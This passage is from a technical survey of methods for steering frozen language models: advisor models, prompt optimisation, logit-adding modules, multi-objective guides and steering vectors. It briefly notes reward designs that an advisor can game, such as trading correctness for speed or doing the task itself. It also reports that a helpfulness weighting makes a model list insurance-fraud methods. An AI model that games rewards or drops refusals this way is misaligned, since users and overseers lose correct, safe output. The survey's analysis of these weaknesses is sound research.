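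Asawa and colleagues divided 149 faults into 100 for training and 49 for testing. They then removed the training faults that Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed to fix in five attempts without advice, which left 56. The removed faults would mostly have produced groups of equal rewards, from which the advisor learns nothing. The advisor gave advice after every five actions. The last column below gives an estimate of the average reward, which is the share of resolved faults multiplied by $1 - \text{steps}/80$. This estimate assumes that resolved and unresolved runs had the same average length.

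| Set-up | Resolved | Average steps | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 61.2% | 19.1 | 0.47 |
| With untrained advisor | 52.6% | 13.7 | 0.44 |
| With trained advisor | 61.2% | 14.4 | 0.50 |

With the untrained advisor, which had instructions to save steps, the agent was faster but made fewer correct fixes. Training the advisor restored the number of correct fixes and kept most of the speed gain. Telling Gemini to be efficient, without an advisor, made no significant difference.

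The reward can still favor speed over correctness. Halving a run from 20 steps to 10 raises the speed factor from 0.75 to 0.875, so the average reward would rise even if the agent failed on up to one in seven of the faults it used to fix. A designer who finds this trade unacceptable would need a smaller speed bonus.

For one fault, the untrained advisor wrote a long plan with headings, sample code and a guess at the cause. After training, it told the agent to inspect one property first and gave the search command to find it.

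### Learning preferences from scores

Three further tasks tested whether an advisor can discover what particular people want when the only signal is a score. In one, the system writes reviews for named users, each of whom has a preferred length between 10 and 1,000 words. The reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + |L - P|/P}$$

for a review of $L$ words and a preference of $P$. The other two tasks involve the reading level of a review and the style of a worked mathematics solution. With GPT-4o mini as the frozen model, trained advisors scored 0.94 on length, 99.6% on reading level and 0.948 on mathematics style. GEPA and a method that writes a profile of each user barely improved on the untrained set-ups. The advisors even beat a prompt that listed everyone's true preferences, since the frozen model had to find the relevant line in that list and obey it.

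With 100 users instead of a handful, GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 on length by itself, 0.63 with the full list of preferences, and 0.85 with the trained advisor. The lower scores look better than they are because a review that is too short always earns more than 0.5, so a system that wrote one word for every user would also score above 0.5.

The advisor's instruction also told it to think about the length of the review, which narrows the search considerably. When Asawa and colleagues removed that hint, the score after five epochs was 0.749 instead of 0.941, and the advisor needed 20 epochs to catch up. For a user who liked ten-word reviews, the trained advisor supplied a complete sample review of about the right length. The reward does not distinguish advising from answering, so an advisor can score well by doing the task itself.

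### Moving an advisor to another model

Because the advice is text, a trained advisor can be attached to a model that took no part in its training.

| Task | Trained with | Used with | Alone | With advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 | 31.2 | 53.6 |
| Tax, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Kalamang, chrF | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Kalamang, chrF | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
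| Software faults, steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| Software faults, steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Review length, reward | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.433 | 0.836 |

GPT-5 did far worse on taxes than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and Asawa and colleagues can't explain why. The GPT-5.2 result is therefore more informative than the GPT-5 result, although it rests on the same 25 cases. On Kalamang, the advisor added little to GPT-5, which already had most of the information the advisor could provide. The paper's abstract reports that the software advisor cut Gemini 3 Pro's steps by 24.6%, but that percentage matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reduction for Gemini 3 Pro works out at 17%.

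The sample advice is better evidence than transfer that the advice is interpretable, because a person can read it and see why it would help. Asawa and colleagues take the transfer as a sign of interpretability, but transfer alone cannot show this, since RLPrompt's unreadable prompts also transferred between models.

### Where advice falls short

If the large model's weights are available, training them directly works better than training an advisor. Asawa and colleagues compared the two approaches on Kalamang with Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 31.17 on its own. Reinforcement learning on the whole model raised this to 42.38. Keeping the model frozen and training a 3-billion-weight advisor for it raised the score to 38.98, about 70% of the gain. Both scores were still rising when training stopped after 20 epochs, so longer training could widen or narrow the gap.

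An advisor also needs to supply information that the frozen model lacks. Training an advisor for GPT-4o mini brought no significant improvement on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The tasks with large gains involve an obscure language, detailed rules or private preferences, which the frozen model could not have learned well beforehand.

Asawa and colleagues report that advisors trained on review length or mathematics style did not reduce accuracy on MATH-500, and conclude that the method avoids catastrophic forgetting. Later results from Google are less reassuring. In *AdviSD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained advisors with GRPO on one tool-use benchmark and tested them on four others without retraining. The average score rose by less than one point. On airline customer service, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 87.3% to 82.7%, although scores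 varied considerably between training runs.

### The case for searching instead of training

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, argue that reinforcement learning wastes most of what an attempt can teach. A failed program may produce an error message that names the faulty line, yet GRPO reduces the whole attempt to one number. GEPA has a language model read the record and rewrite the prompt accordingly. It keeps a pool of candidate prompts and repeats the following cycle:

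1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the frozen model with it on a few training examples.
2. Show a language model the prompt, the full record of the attempts, the scores and any written feedback, and ask for a better prompt.
3. Test the new prompt on the same examples. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and evaluate it on a validation set.

The first step chooses a prompt using a Pareto front that treats each validation example as a separate objective. A prompt that is best on even one example can stay in the pool, and prompts that are best on more examples are more likely to be chosen. Always choosing the prompt with the best average score gave a smaller improvement on four tasks, 6.1 points against 12.4, because the search kept refining one idea.

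Qwen3-8B's average score on six tasks was 45.2 before optimisation, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 after GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GRPO scored higher than GEPA only on the AIME-2025 mathematics competition, by 38 to 32. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points.

This GRPO run trained the task model's own weights, so the experiment does not compare GEPA with an advisor. GEPA also used written feedback, which GRPO did not. Asawa and colleagues did compare GEPA with an advisor, giving both methods the same number of reward evaluations. They argue that a fixed prompt has limited space and must serve every input, whereas an advisor can store far more in its weights and give only the advice each input needs. For the preference tasks, they asked GEPA's developers to confirm that the setup was fair. But those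 tasks provide only scores, so GEPA could not use written feedback, its main advantage. Asawa and colleagues did not run GEPA on the software task because of the cost and because GEPA is not designed for multi-turn work.

*AdviSD* tests the approach separately on two tool-use benchmarks, with Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the frozen models. GRPO-trained advisors beat GEPA in all four comparisons, by 0.9 to 3.7 points, a much smaller lead than on Kalamang. Untrained small advisors again made the frozen models perform worse. The test also includes a control that the original work lacked, in which the large model advises itself. On one benchmark, Claude did better with its own advice (60.4%) than with the GRPO-trained advisor's (58.9%).

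*AdviSD*'s method gives the advisor some of the written feedback that GEPA uses. After an imperfect attempt, a language model marks any advice that should have been different and explains how. A copy of the advisor that is given this explanation then teaches the original, which works without it. Training mostly skips corrections to advice that seems to have had little influence on the frozen model, and otherwise continues with GRPO. The method raised scores by 3.9 to 6.4 points over GRPO alone.

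Some of GEPA's developers have since qualified their case for prompt optimisation. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, who include GEPA's first author and two Advisor Models authors, state that prompt optimisation alone typically cannot match weight updates. They alternate GEPA with reinforcement learning on the whole task model, and the combination performs better than either method alone. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) suggests that GEPA's performance may be limited because it makes a few large changes to a prompt, while reinforcement learning takes many small steps.

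Reinforcement learning can also produce a fixed prompt. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, object that an advisor must run on every query. Their 9-billion-parameter model reads ten of the frozen model's attempts and writes one prompt for the whole task, after which it is no longer needed. Trained with GRPO, it beat GEPA on two of three benchmarks and lost on the third, 0.466 to 0.508. GEPA had the advantage of a much stronger model to write its revisions.

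*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) keeps the per-input advisor but drops reinforcement learning, for tasks where each attempt takes minutes. The frozen agent tries every training question under several strategies, a teacher with access to the grades writes the advice that would have helped, and a small advisor learns to write that advice from the question alone. This raised a financial research agent's score on a public benchmark from 52.9% to 56.6%. The advisor can learn which fix suits which kind of question, but a fact the teacher took from one graded answer doesn't help it unless the question also contains that fact.

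## UniR: a small model that adjusts next-token probabilities

An advisor can only add text to the frozen model's input, and the frozen model may not follow it. UniR (Universal Reasoner), which Kim and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, instead changes the frozen model's logits before a token is picked. Its steering policy is a small language model called the reasoning module. The module reads the same text as the frozen model, and the program adds its logits to the frozen model's. In the main experiments, the module has 1 or 1.5 billion weights, a third to a half of the frozen model's 3 billion.

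### From a reward to a sum of logits

The derivation starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, described earlier, with the frozen model $\pi_b$ as the reference:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_b(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula rates complete responses, so it doesn't say which token to pick next.

The next step comes from Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*. They write the reward as the log-probability of the response under a second language model $\pi_r$, which in UniR is the module:

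$$\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y) = \log \pi_r(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Log-probabilities are never positive, so the equation cannot hold for a reward of 1. But adding the same constant to the reward of every response leaves the best policy unchanged, because $Z(x)$ absorbs the constant. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the only two possible responses have rewards of 1 and 0. Subtracting 1.31 from both rewards gives −0.31 and −1.31, which are the log-probabilities from a module that gives the responses probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Xu and colleagues prove that every reward has an equivalent for which the equation holds.

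Substituting the module for the reward turns the best policy into a product over tokens:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \prod_t \pi_b(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

UniR uses each factor of this product as the rule for choosing one token:

$$\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi_b(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{Z_t}.$$

Multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms, and a softmax ignores constants, so this is the same as adding the two models' logits.

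Applying the formula for whole responses to single tokens is only approximate. The formula divides once by $Z(x)$, whereas sampling token by token divides by a new $Z_t$ at every position, which depends on the tokens already chosen. The exact rule for one token adds $Q^*/\beta$ to the frozen model's log-probability. Here $Q^*$ is a soft Q-value like those in RLPrompt, meaning the expected future reward after that token minus the KL penalty for steering towards that reward. A single module can learn these values because training can move its logits anywhere. Kim and colleagues show that if training reaches the best policy, the module's log-probabilities match $Q^*/\beta$ up to a constant shared by all tokens at that position. The approximation matters more when someone adds together several modules that were trained separately.

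### Training the module alone

For each mathematics problem, the combined policy samples eight responses. A program checks the final answers and gives a reward of 1 or 0, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages. The update changes only the module. If $z_k$ is the module's logit for token $k$, then

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_t)}{\partial z_k} = \mathbb{1}[k = y_t] - \pi_\theta(k).$$

After a good response, the logits of the chosen tokens go up, and those of the other tokens go down in proportion to their combined probability. No gradient has to pass back through the frozen model, which saves memory. On an 80-gigabyte GPU, UniR could process batches of 128, compared with 64 for LoRA and 32 for training the whole 3-billion-weight model. It saves less time, because the frozen model still has to run. A training step took 6.29 seconds, compared with 4.67 for LoRA and 7.87 for the whole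 model.

The paper oversimplifies the ratio that GRPO clips, which is between a token's new and old probabilities. It states that the frozen model's part cancels out, leaving the ratio of the module's own probabilities. This omits $Z_t$, which changes whenever the module does. For example, if the frozen model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an update moves the module's probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, the first token's combined probability rises from 0.9 to 0.93. The true ratio is therefore 1.03, but the simplified ratio is 1.2, which reaches the usual clipping limit.

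Kim and colleagues also set the KL penalty to zero in their experiments to give the module more freedom to explore. The theory assumes a nonzero penalty for diverging from the frozen model, so it explains the reason for adding logits better than it describes what the trained module has learned.

### Mathematics results, with and without sampling

The next table gives average scores, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 divides the logits by 0.6 before the softmax, which makes likely tokens somewhat more likely. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. The LoRA and full GRPO rows come from training the 3-billion-weight model itself.

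| Set-up | Qwen, temp. 0.6 | Qwen, greedy | Llama, temp. 0.6 | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 33.7 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 26.1 |
| With untrained module | 35.2 | 36.1 | 25.5 | 27.2 |
| GRPO with LoRA | 38.5 | 42.8 | 25.6 | 30.8 |
| Full GRPO | 40.3 | 44.8 | 25.4 | 30.6 |
| UniR | 42.7 | 43.9 | 33.3 | 36.0 |

With sampling, UniR beats full GRPO by 2.4 points on Qwen and 7.9 on Llama. With greedy decoding, its lead on Llama shrinks to 5.4 points, and on Qwen it falls 0.9 points behind. The Qwen deficit comes from only two problems in the AIME 2024 competition, where UniR solved three of the 30 problems and full GRPO solved five. On the other four benchmarks, UniR averages 52.4 and full GRPO 51.8.

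Kim and colleagues suggest that sampling hurts full GRPO more because training has narrowed the model to a few high-reward responses. But a model that narrow would write almost the same text at either temperature. A simpler explanation is that adding the logits of two models that agree makes the distribution sharper. If both give one token a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2, the combination gives them 0.94 and 0.06. UniR at temperature 0.6 may therefore behave like a single model at a lower temperature. The Qwen results fit this explanation: switching from greedy decoding to sampling lowered the frozen model's score by 1.9 points, but by only 0.9 with an untrained module attached. The Llama results show no such difference. Testing each method at its own best temperature would help settle this.

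The full GRPO runs may also have performed worse than they could have. They kept a KL penalty that UniR did not use, and their training was unstable. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, their gradient size once reached 3,888, while UniR's never exceeded 1.5 in the same number of steps. With a frozen 7-billion-weight model, the two methods scored 49.65 and 48.86, a gap smaller than the spread in the full GRPO results.

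It matters that the module trains with the frozen model attached. After training, the Qwen module averages 33.1 by itself, about the same as the frozen model alone, but the two together average 42.7. RAST, which trains a small model on its own and then adds the resulting change in its logits to the frozen model's logits, scored 36.3 with models of the same sizes.

### Larger models and time per token

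A module trained with a 3-billion-weight model can steer a larger one without further training. Such modules raised the average score of an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 33.7 to 35.5 and that of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from 51.1 to 53.6. A module with 0.5 billion weights raised the 14-billion-weight model to 52.8. The Qwen module had added 9 points to the 3-billion-weight model it was trained with, so most of the benefit did not carry over to the larger one.

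The two models need the same vocabulary. When Kim and colleagues used an approximate mapping between vocabularies to attach a Llama module to a Qwen model, the score fell from 35.6 without the module to 18.3 with it. An untrained Llama module lowered the score to 12.7, so some of the benefit of training transferred.

Running a second model for every token also slows generation. The frozen Llama model takes 0.0262 seconds per token alone and 0.0414 with the module, an increase of 58%. Speculative decoding, in which one model drafts several tokens and the program checks them in parallel, reduces the time with the module to 0.0279 seconds, 6% more than for the frozen model alone.

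### Mixing modules with weights

Because UniR works by addition, a user can attach several modules, each trained on its own reward, and choose how strongly each one acts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \log \pi_b(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \sum_i \alpha_i \log \pi_r^{\,i}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log Z_t.$$

The mixing weights $\alpha_i$ can change from one request to the next without retraining. Kim and colleagues call this way of combining modules the "principled solution" for a weighted sum of rewards. They argue that the best policy for $\sum_i \alpha_i r_i$ under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_b \prod_i \exp(\alpha_i r_i/\beta)$. Replacing each reward with its module's log-probabilities and taking the logarithm gives the formula above.

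The argument is correct for whole responses. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) states a similar result for multiplying policies, also for whole responses. The argument fails when the program samples one token at a time, as a two-token example shows.

In this example, the frozen model writes a or b, then c or d, with equal probability at each step, so the four responses ac, ad, bc and bd each have probability 1/4. Reward 1 is 2 for ac and 0 otherwise, while reward 2 is 2 for ad and 0 otherwise. $\beta$ and both mixing weights are 1.

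The summed reward is 2 for ac and ad and 0 for bc and bd. The best policy makes each response likely in proportion to $e^{r}$, so it starts with a with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^2 + e^2}{e^2 + e^2 + 1 + 1} = \frac{14.78}{16.78} \approx 0.88.$$

Now train the best module for each reward separately. The soft Q-value of a first token is the logarithm of the average of $e^{r}$ over what the frozen model might write next. For reward 1,

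$$Q_1(a) = \log \frac{e^2 + 1}{2} \approx 1.43, \qquad Q_1(b) = \log \frac{1 + 1}{2} = 0.$$

Reward 2 only swaps the roles of c and d, so $Q_2$ has the same two values. Adding the modules gives a an advantage of 2.87 over b, and

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{2.87}}{e^{2.87} + 1} \approx 0.95.$$

The correct advantage is $\log\frac{e^2+e^2}{2} = 2$. The first module's value of 1.43 is calculated as if that module will steer the next token towards c, and the second module's value is calculated the same way for d. The sum counts both outcomes, but only one can happen. After a, the modules' equal pushes towards c and d correctly cancel out, so the whole error is in the first token.

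The mixture earns more reward than the true optimum, 1.89 against 1.76, but its KL divergence from the frozen model is also higher, 0.48 against 0.33. Reward minus divergence is 1.41 for the mixture and 1.43 for the optimum. The difference is small here, but the extra reward does not make up for the extra divergence. The mixture still moves too far from the frozen model when the mixing weights add up to 1. With a weight of one half on each reward, the optimum picks a with probability 0.73 and the mixture with probability 0.81.

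Robotics researchers had already studied this error. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, averaged the Q-values of separate policies, for example to make a robot arm stack Lego blocks while avoiding a tower. They note that adding Q-values does not generally give those of the combined task, and prove a limit on the loss that grows with the difference between the policies. The mixture is close to optimal when the policies agree, or when each is indifferent to the other's choices. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) calls such a mixture "optimistic", because it assumes that the best returns of both tasks are achievable at once. The guarantee is therefore weakest for conflicting rewards. (Even an exact weighted sum has limits, which a later section covers.)

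### German mathematics and hospital records

Kim and colleagues tested mixing two modules on German mathematics problems that the model had to solve in English. They weighted a mathematics module by $\alpha$ and a German-to-English translation module by $1 - \alpha$. GPT-4.1-nano graded each response for correctness and "translation quality". The frozen model alone wrote good English but got few answers right, because it tended to translate the question without solving it. Adding only the translation module raised accuracy, although that module had never trained on mathematics. As $\alpha$ rose, accuracy generally improved further and the translation score tended to fall.

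In one problem, Billy prepares 60 potatoes, spending 90 seconds peeling and 5 seconds cutting each. With the mathematics module alone, the model gave the right answer, 95 minutes, but in German. With the translation module alone, it answered in English but wrote about carrots and gave 6.5 minutes. When the two modules were weighted equally, it answered correctly in English. The "translation quality" score measures only whether the response is in fluent English, so the carrots would not have lowered it.

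The experiment shows that adjusting the weights controls the model's behavior. It doesn't test the claim about weighted sums, which would require training another module on the summed reward and comparing the two. For ordinary translation, the researchers did train one module on the equally weighted sum of a word-overlap score (BLEU) and a learned quality score. From English to German, it reached a BLEU of 27.0, compared with 25.3 for full GRPO. With greedy decoding, the scores were 27.9 and 26.9, respectively.

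Combining modules reduced accuracy on hospital records. A module trained to predict readmission was right in 52.9% of cases on its own, but in only 44.9% when combined with a second module trained to predict length of stay. Accuracy on length of stay fell from 67.8% to 61.8%. But the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by about two points on both tasks. Kim and colleagues warn that modules with conflicting rewards may interfere with one another, but the failures they illustrate are misread word problems.

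### PARM and UniARM: one guide for all weights

GenARM, the source of UniR's reward formula, steers in the same way but learns without reinforcement learning. Its small model, here called a guide, trains on pairs of responses in which people or a scoring model preferred one, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta_r \big[\log \pi_r(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_r(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big),$$

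where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta_r$ is a fixed setting. The loss falls as the guide makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. For several objectives, Xu and colleagues train one guide each and add their logits with the user's weights, which exposes the method to the error in the two-token example.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, object that guides trained separately can conflict when added. They train one guide that takes the user's weights as an input. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to a weight matrix of the network. PARM puts a small matrix between them and computes part of it from the user's weights $\alpha$:

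$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + s\, B\, W(\alpha)\, A.$$

In the experiments, the part that depends on $\alpha$ is only a four-by-four matrix. Each training step draws random weights for the objectives, computes the preference loss for each objective, and minimises the weighted sum, so the guide learns each compromise directly.

In *UniARM*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue that PARM still keeps separate parameters for each objective and that these interfere with each other. Their guide computes one set of features for all objectives, then scales and shifts each feature by amounts that depend on the user's weights. They add a second loss, for which they label each pair by the weighted total of its scores.

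Both papers test their guides on questions that invite harmful answers, with Alpaca-7B as the frozen model. Two reward models score the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness at eleven settings of the user's weights on the two rewards, and the average scores at each setting form a reward vector. The baseline MOD, from *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, trains a copy of the language model for each objective and combines the copies' logits. To get the inner product in the table, each average score is multiplied by the user's weight for it, the two products are added, and the sums are averaged over the settings.

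| Method | Hypervolume, PARM's test | Inner product, PARM's test | Hypervolume, UniARM's test | Inner product, UniARM's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 | 88.73 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 | 97.68 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | – | – | 129.16 | 3.58 |

The inner product is the average weighted sum of the scores, so any general rise in the scores increases it. The papers present it as a measure of how closely responses match the user's wishes, but it doesn't show whether a user who asks for 70% helpfulness gets that balance. It is also less stable than hypervolume, since GenARM's inner product more than doubled from one paper to the other.

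Without its second loss, UniARM's hypervolume drops to 123.53, which removes about a quarter of its lead over PARM. Reward-model scores determine both the labels for this loss and the test results, so part of the gain may reflect biases in those scores. The lead is smaller when the same 7-billion-weight guides steer Alpaca-65B, with hypervolumes of 131.81 for UniARM and 120.85 for PARM.

In a separate test, Lin and colleagues added humour as a third objective and used guides with 1.1 billion weights to steer Llama-2-7B-Chat. PARM's hypervolume was 82.12, compared with 44.38 for three GenARM guides. PARM took 39 seconds to write 512 tokens and GenARM took 48, because PARM runs only one guide.

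Users who set the weights can also switch off a safeguard. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. The model refuses when all the weight is on harmlessness, but lists methods when all the weight is on helpfulness.

### Protecting the worst-served objective

Sometimes nobody knows the right weights, or one objective must not fall too low. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, choose the weights during generation so as to protect whichever objective is doing worst. They write this as a game in which the policy $\pi$ tries to maximise a total while an opponent picks the weights $w$ that make it smallest:

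$$\max_\pi \min_w\; \lambda \sum_g w_g V_g(\pi) - \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

$V_g$ is the predicted final reward on objective $g$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly rewards count against the KL penalty. A trained network supplies the predictions. The method then builds a response in blocks of, for example, 16 tokens:

1. The frozen model samples 16 candidate blocks.
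2. The value network predicts each candidate's final reward on every objective.
3. An optimiser finds the weights that are worst for the policy, given these candidates.
4. The program keeps the candidate with the highest total under those weights and moves on to the next block.

Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, with predicted rewards of (0.9, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5). With equal weights, the first scores higher, 0.6 to 0.5. The opponent puts all the weight on the second objective because that lowers the first candidate's total to 0.3 and leaves the second's at 0.5. The program therefore keeps the second candidate.

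GPT-4o scored responses from a frozen model with 2 billion parameters for helpfulness and harmlessness. A steered response won if the lower of its two scores beat the lower score of an unsteered response. The robust method won 59.1% of the time and equal weights won 57.6%. With about a thousand test prompts, that gap is no larger than the sampling error of either figure. Finding the robust method's weights raises the time per 100 tokens only from 3.14 to 3.28 seconds, but the frozen model alone needs 0.32. Son and colleagues recovered that speed by training the whole model on the robust method's outputs, and the resulting model won 57.9% of the time.

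On another dataset, with up to ten objectives, the worst reward fell as the number of objectives grew, though the robust method still did better than equal weighting. The method also assumes that the rewards are on the same scale. If one reward runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10, the first will nearly always look like the worst-served objective.

### Objectives that pay for influence

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, borrow a model from economics in which several parties pay one agent to act for them. In their May 2026 system, CAGE, each objective $j$ offers a payment $y^j$ for each of the 50 likeliest next tokens. A payment can't be negative, and it can't exceed $w^j q^j$, the user's weight multiplied by the objective's reward for that token. The frozen model's probabilities $\pi_0$ shift towards the tokens with the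 highest total payment $Y$:

$$\pi(Y) \propto \pi_0 \exp(Y/\tau),$$

where $\tau$ sets the price of moving away from the frozen model. Each objective's payoff is its expected weighted reward minus its expected payment. If other objectives already pay for a token it favours, it can pay less. At each token, a solver adjusts the payments in turn until no objective gains by changing its own.

The paper criticises earlier methods for reducing conflicting objectives to one number, but its own theorem implies that the game is a more cautious way of applying the user's weights. The outcome of the game maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, minus two penalties. One is the usual KL penalty, multiplied by the number of objectives. The other grows with the largest relative drop in any candidate token's probability, which keeps the policy from almost ruling a token out.

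On helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B, CAGE's hypervolume was 261.3, against 110.7 for GenARM and 102.6 for PARM. Much of this lead may come from the set-up, because CAGE was trained with the same two reward models used to score the results, while GenARM and PARM were trained on preference pairs. In a fairer comparison, where CAGE used a single guide of PARM's kind, its hypervolume was 176.6. On the three-objective assistant task, CAGE led GenARM by only 7.26 to 7.17.

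In these tests PARM did worse than GenARM, whereas Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both report that it did better. The gap was larger with Alpaca-65B, where PARM's hypervolume was 222.0 and GenARM's was 262.2. Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding and a different set of weights, and either choice can change the hypervolume. So it is still unclear whether a single guide trained on all objectives beats separate guides added together, even though the two-token example shows that adding them is inexact.

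## Steering vectors and adapters with very few trained parameters

The smallest UniR module has half a billion weights because it has to process text and predict tokens by itself. A steering policy that acts inside the frozen model relies on that model for both tasks, so it can be thousands of times smaller. Recent experiments have trained only a few vectors, and then only thirteen parameters.

### One vector per layer

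A steering vector is a list of numbers that a program adds to the residual stream after a given layer. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at token position $t$, steering replaces it with

$$h_{\ell,t} + s_\ell.$$

The vector $s_\ell$ is the same at every position and for every input. Researchers usually obtain such vectors without reinforcement learning, for example by subtracting the model's average activations on negative reviews from those on positive ones. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer.

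The vectors start at zero, so the model initially behaves as if they were absent. For each mathematics problem the model samples several solutions, and a program gives a reward of 1 to those with the correct answer in a box. The training algorithm, RLOO, is a relative of GRPO whose advantage is the reward minus the average for the same problem, without the division by the standard deviation. Because $s_\ell$ enters at every position, its gradient is a sum over positions:

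$$\nabla_{s_\ell} \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \nabla_{h_{\ell,t}} \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so training one vector per layer means training 131,072 parameters, equal to 0.0016% of the model's parameter count. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Steering vectors | All weights trained |
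|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

The vectors recovered about 95% or more of the gain from full training on six of the seven models, and about 70% on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column comes from the researchers' own training runs, and other groups' runs have scored higher. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the researchers' fully trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.3 and their steered one 74.7, while other groups' fully trained versions scored 78.2 to 82.2.

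A model that scores 0.3% before training may simply be failing to present its answers in the required format. Training can fix that without teaching the model any mathematics.

The vectors mainly save memory and communication. For the 14-billion-weight model, the optimiser's memory fell from 13.8 gigabytes to 240 kilobytes, and sending the updated parameters to the sampling program took 0.11 seconds per step instead of 9.94. The vectors save less computation because the large model still has to generate every solution and the gradient still has to pass back through its layers.

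### What the vectors change

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and a partly different team trained one steering vector at a time, each at a different layer, to see what each does. Without training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages 14.3 when sampling at a temperature of 1. Most single vectors raised this to between 35 and 40, compared with 42.9 for vectors at all layers and 43.8 for full training.

The vector at the last layer reached 29.4, about half of the gain from full training. No later layer processes it, so it changes each token's logit by roughly the same amount at every position. This affects a token's probability most when that probability is already moderate. Adding 2 to the logit raises a probability of 0.2 to 0.65, but a probability of 0.001 only to 0.007. The vector mostly changed the first token of the response, making "To" more likely. Putting "To" at the start of the untrained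 model's response raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the word was "Step" and the effect was weaker. With greedy decoding, adding the word worked better than the vector, probably because the vector keeps pushing in the same direction after the first token.

A vector at the second-to-last layer had a larger effect than one at the last layer, and only one block of the network remains to process it. The block's feedforward network (the MLP) produced most of the gain. Adding the vector after the attention step, so that only the MLP could process it, kept more than half of the gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. Adding it after the whole block reduced the effect to about that of a last-layer vector. In Qwen, the rest of the gain came through one attention head, but the vector didn't change which earlier tokens the head read.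 Attention takes a weighted average over positions, so a vector added at every position contributes the same constant to the output whatever the weights are. The second-to-last-layer vector also favoured "To", words about procedure, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and line breaks and comment markers in Python code.

Vectors trained on one model can steer another with the same width and number of layers. In 14 such transfers between general, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of the same model, the transferred vectors achieved a median of 0.34 of the gain from the receiving model's own vectors. The best result was 0.94, from Qwen2.5-1.5B to its instruction-tuned version. The worst was −0.34, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the transferred vectors did harm. The directions are thus partly shared within a family, but transferred vectors need testing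 before use. Unlike a UniR module, they can't be moved to a larger model, because their dimensions would not fit.

### TinyLoRA: thirteen trained numbers

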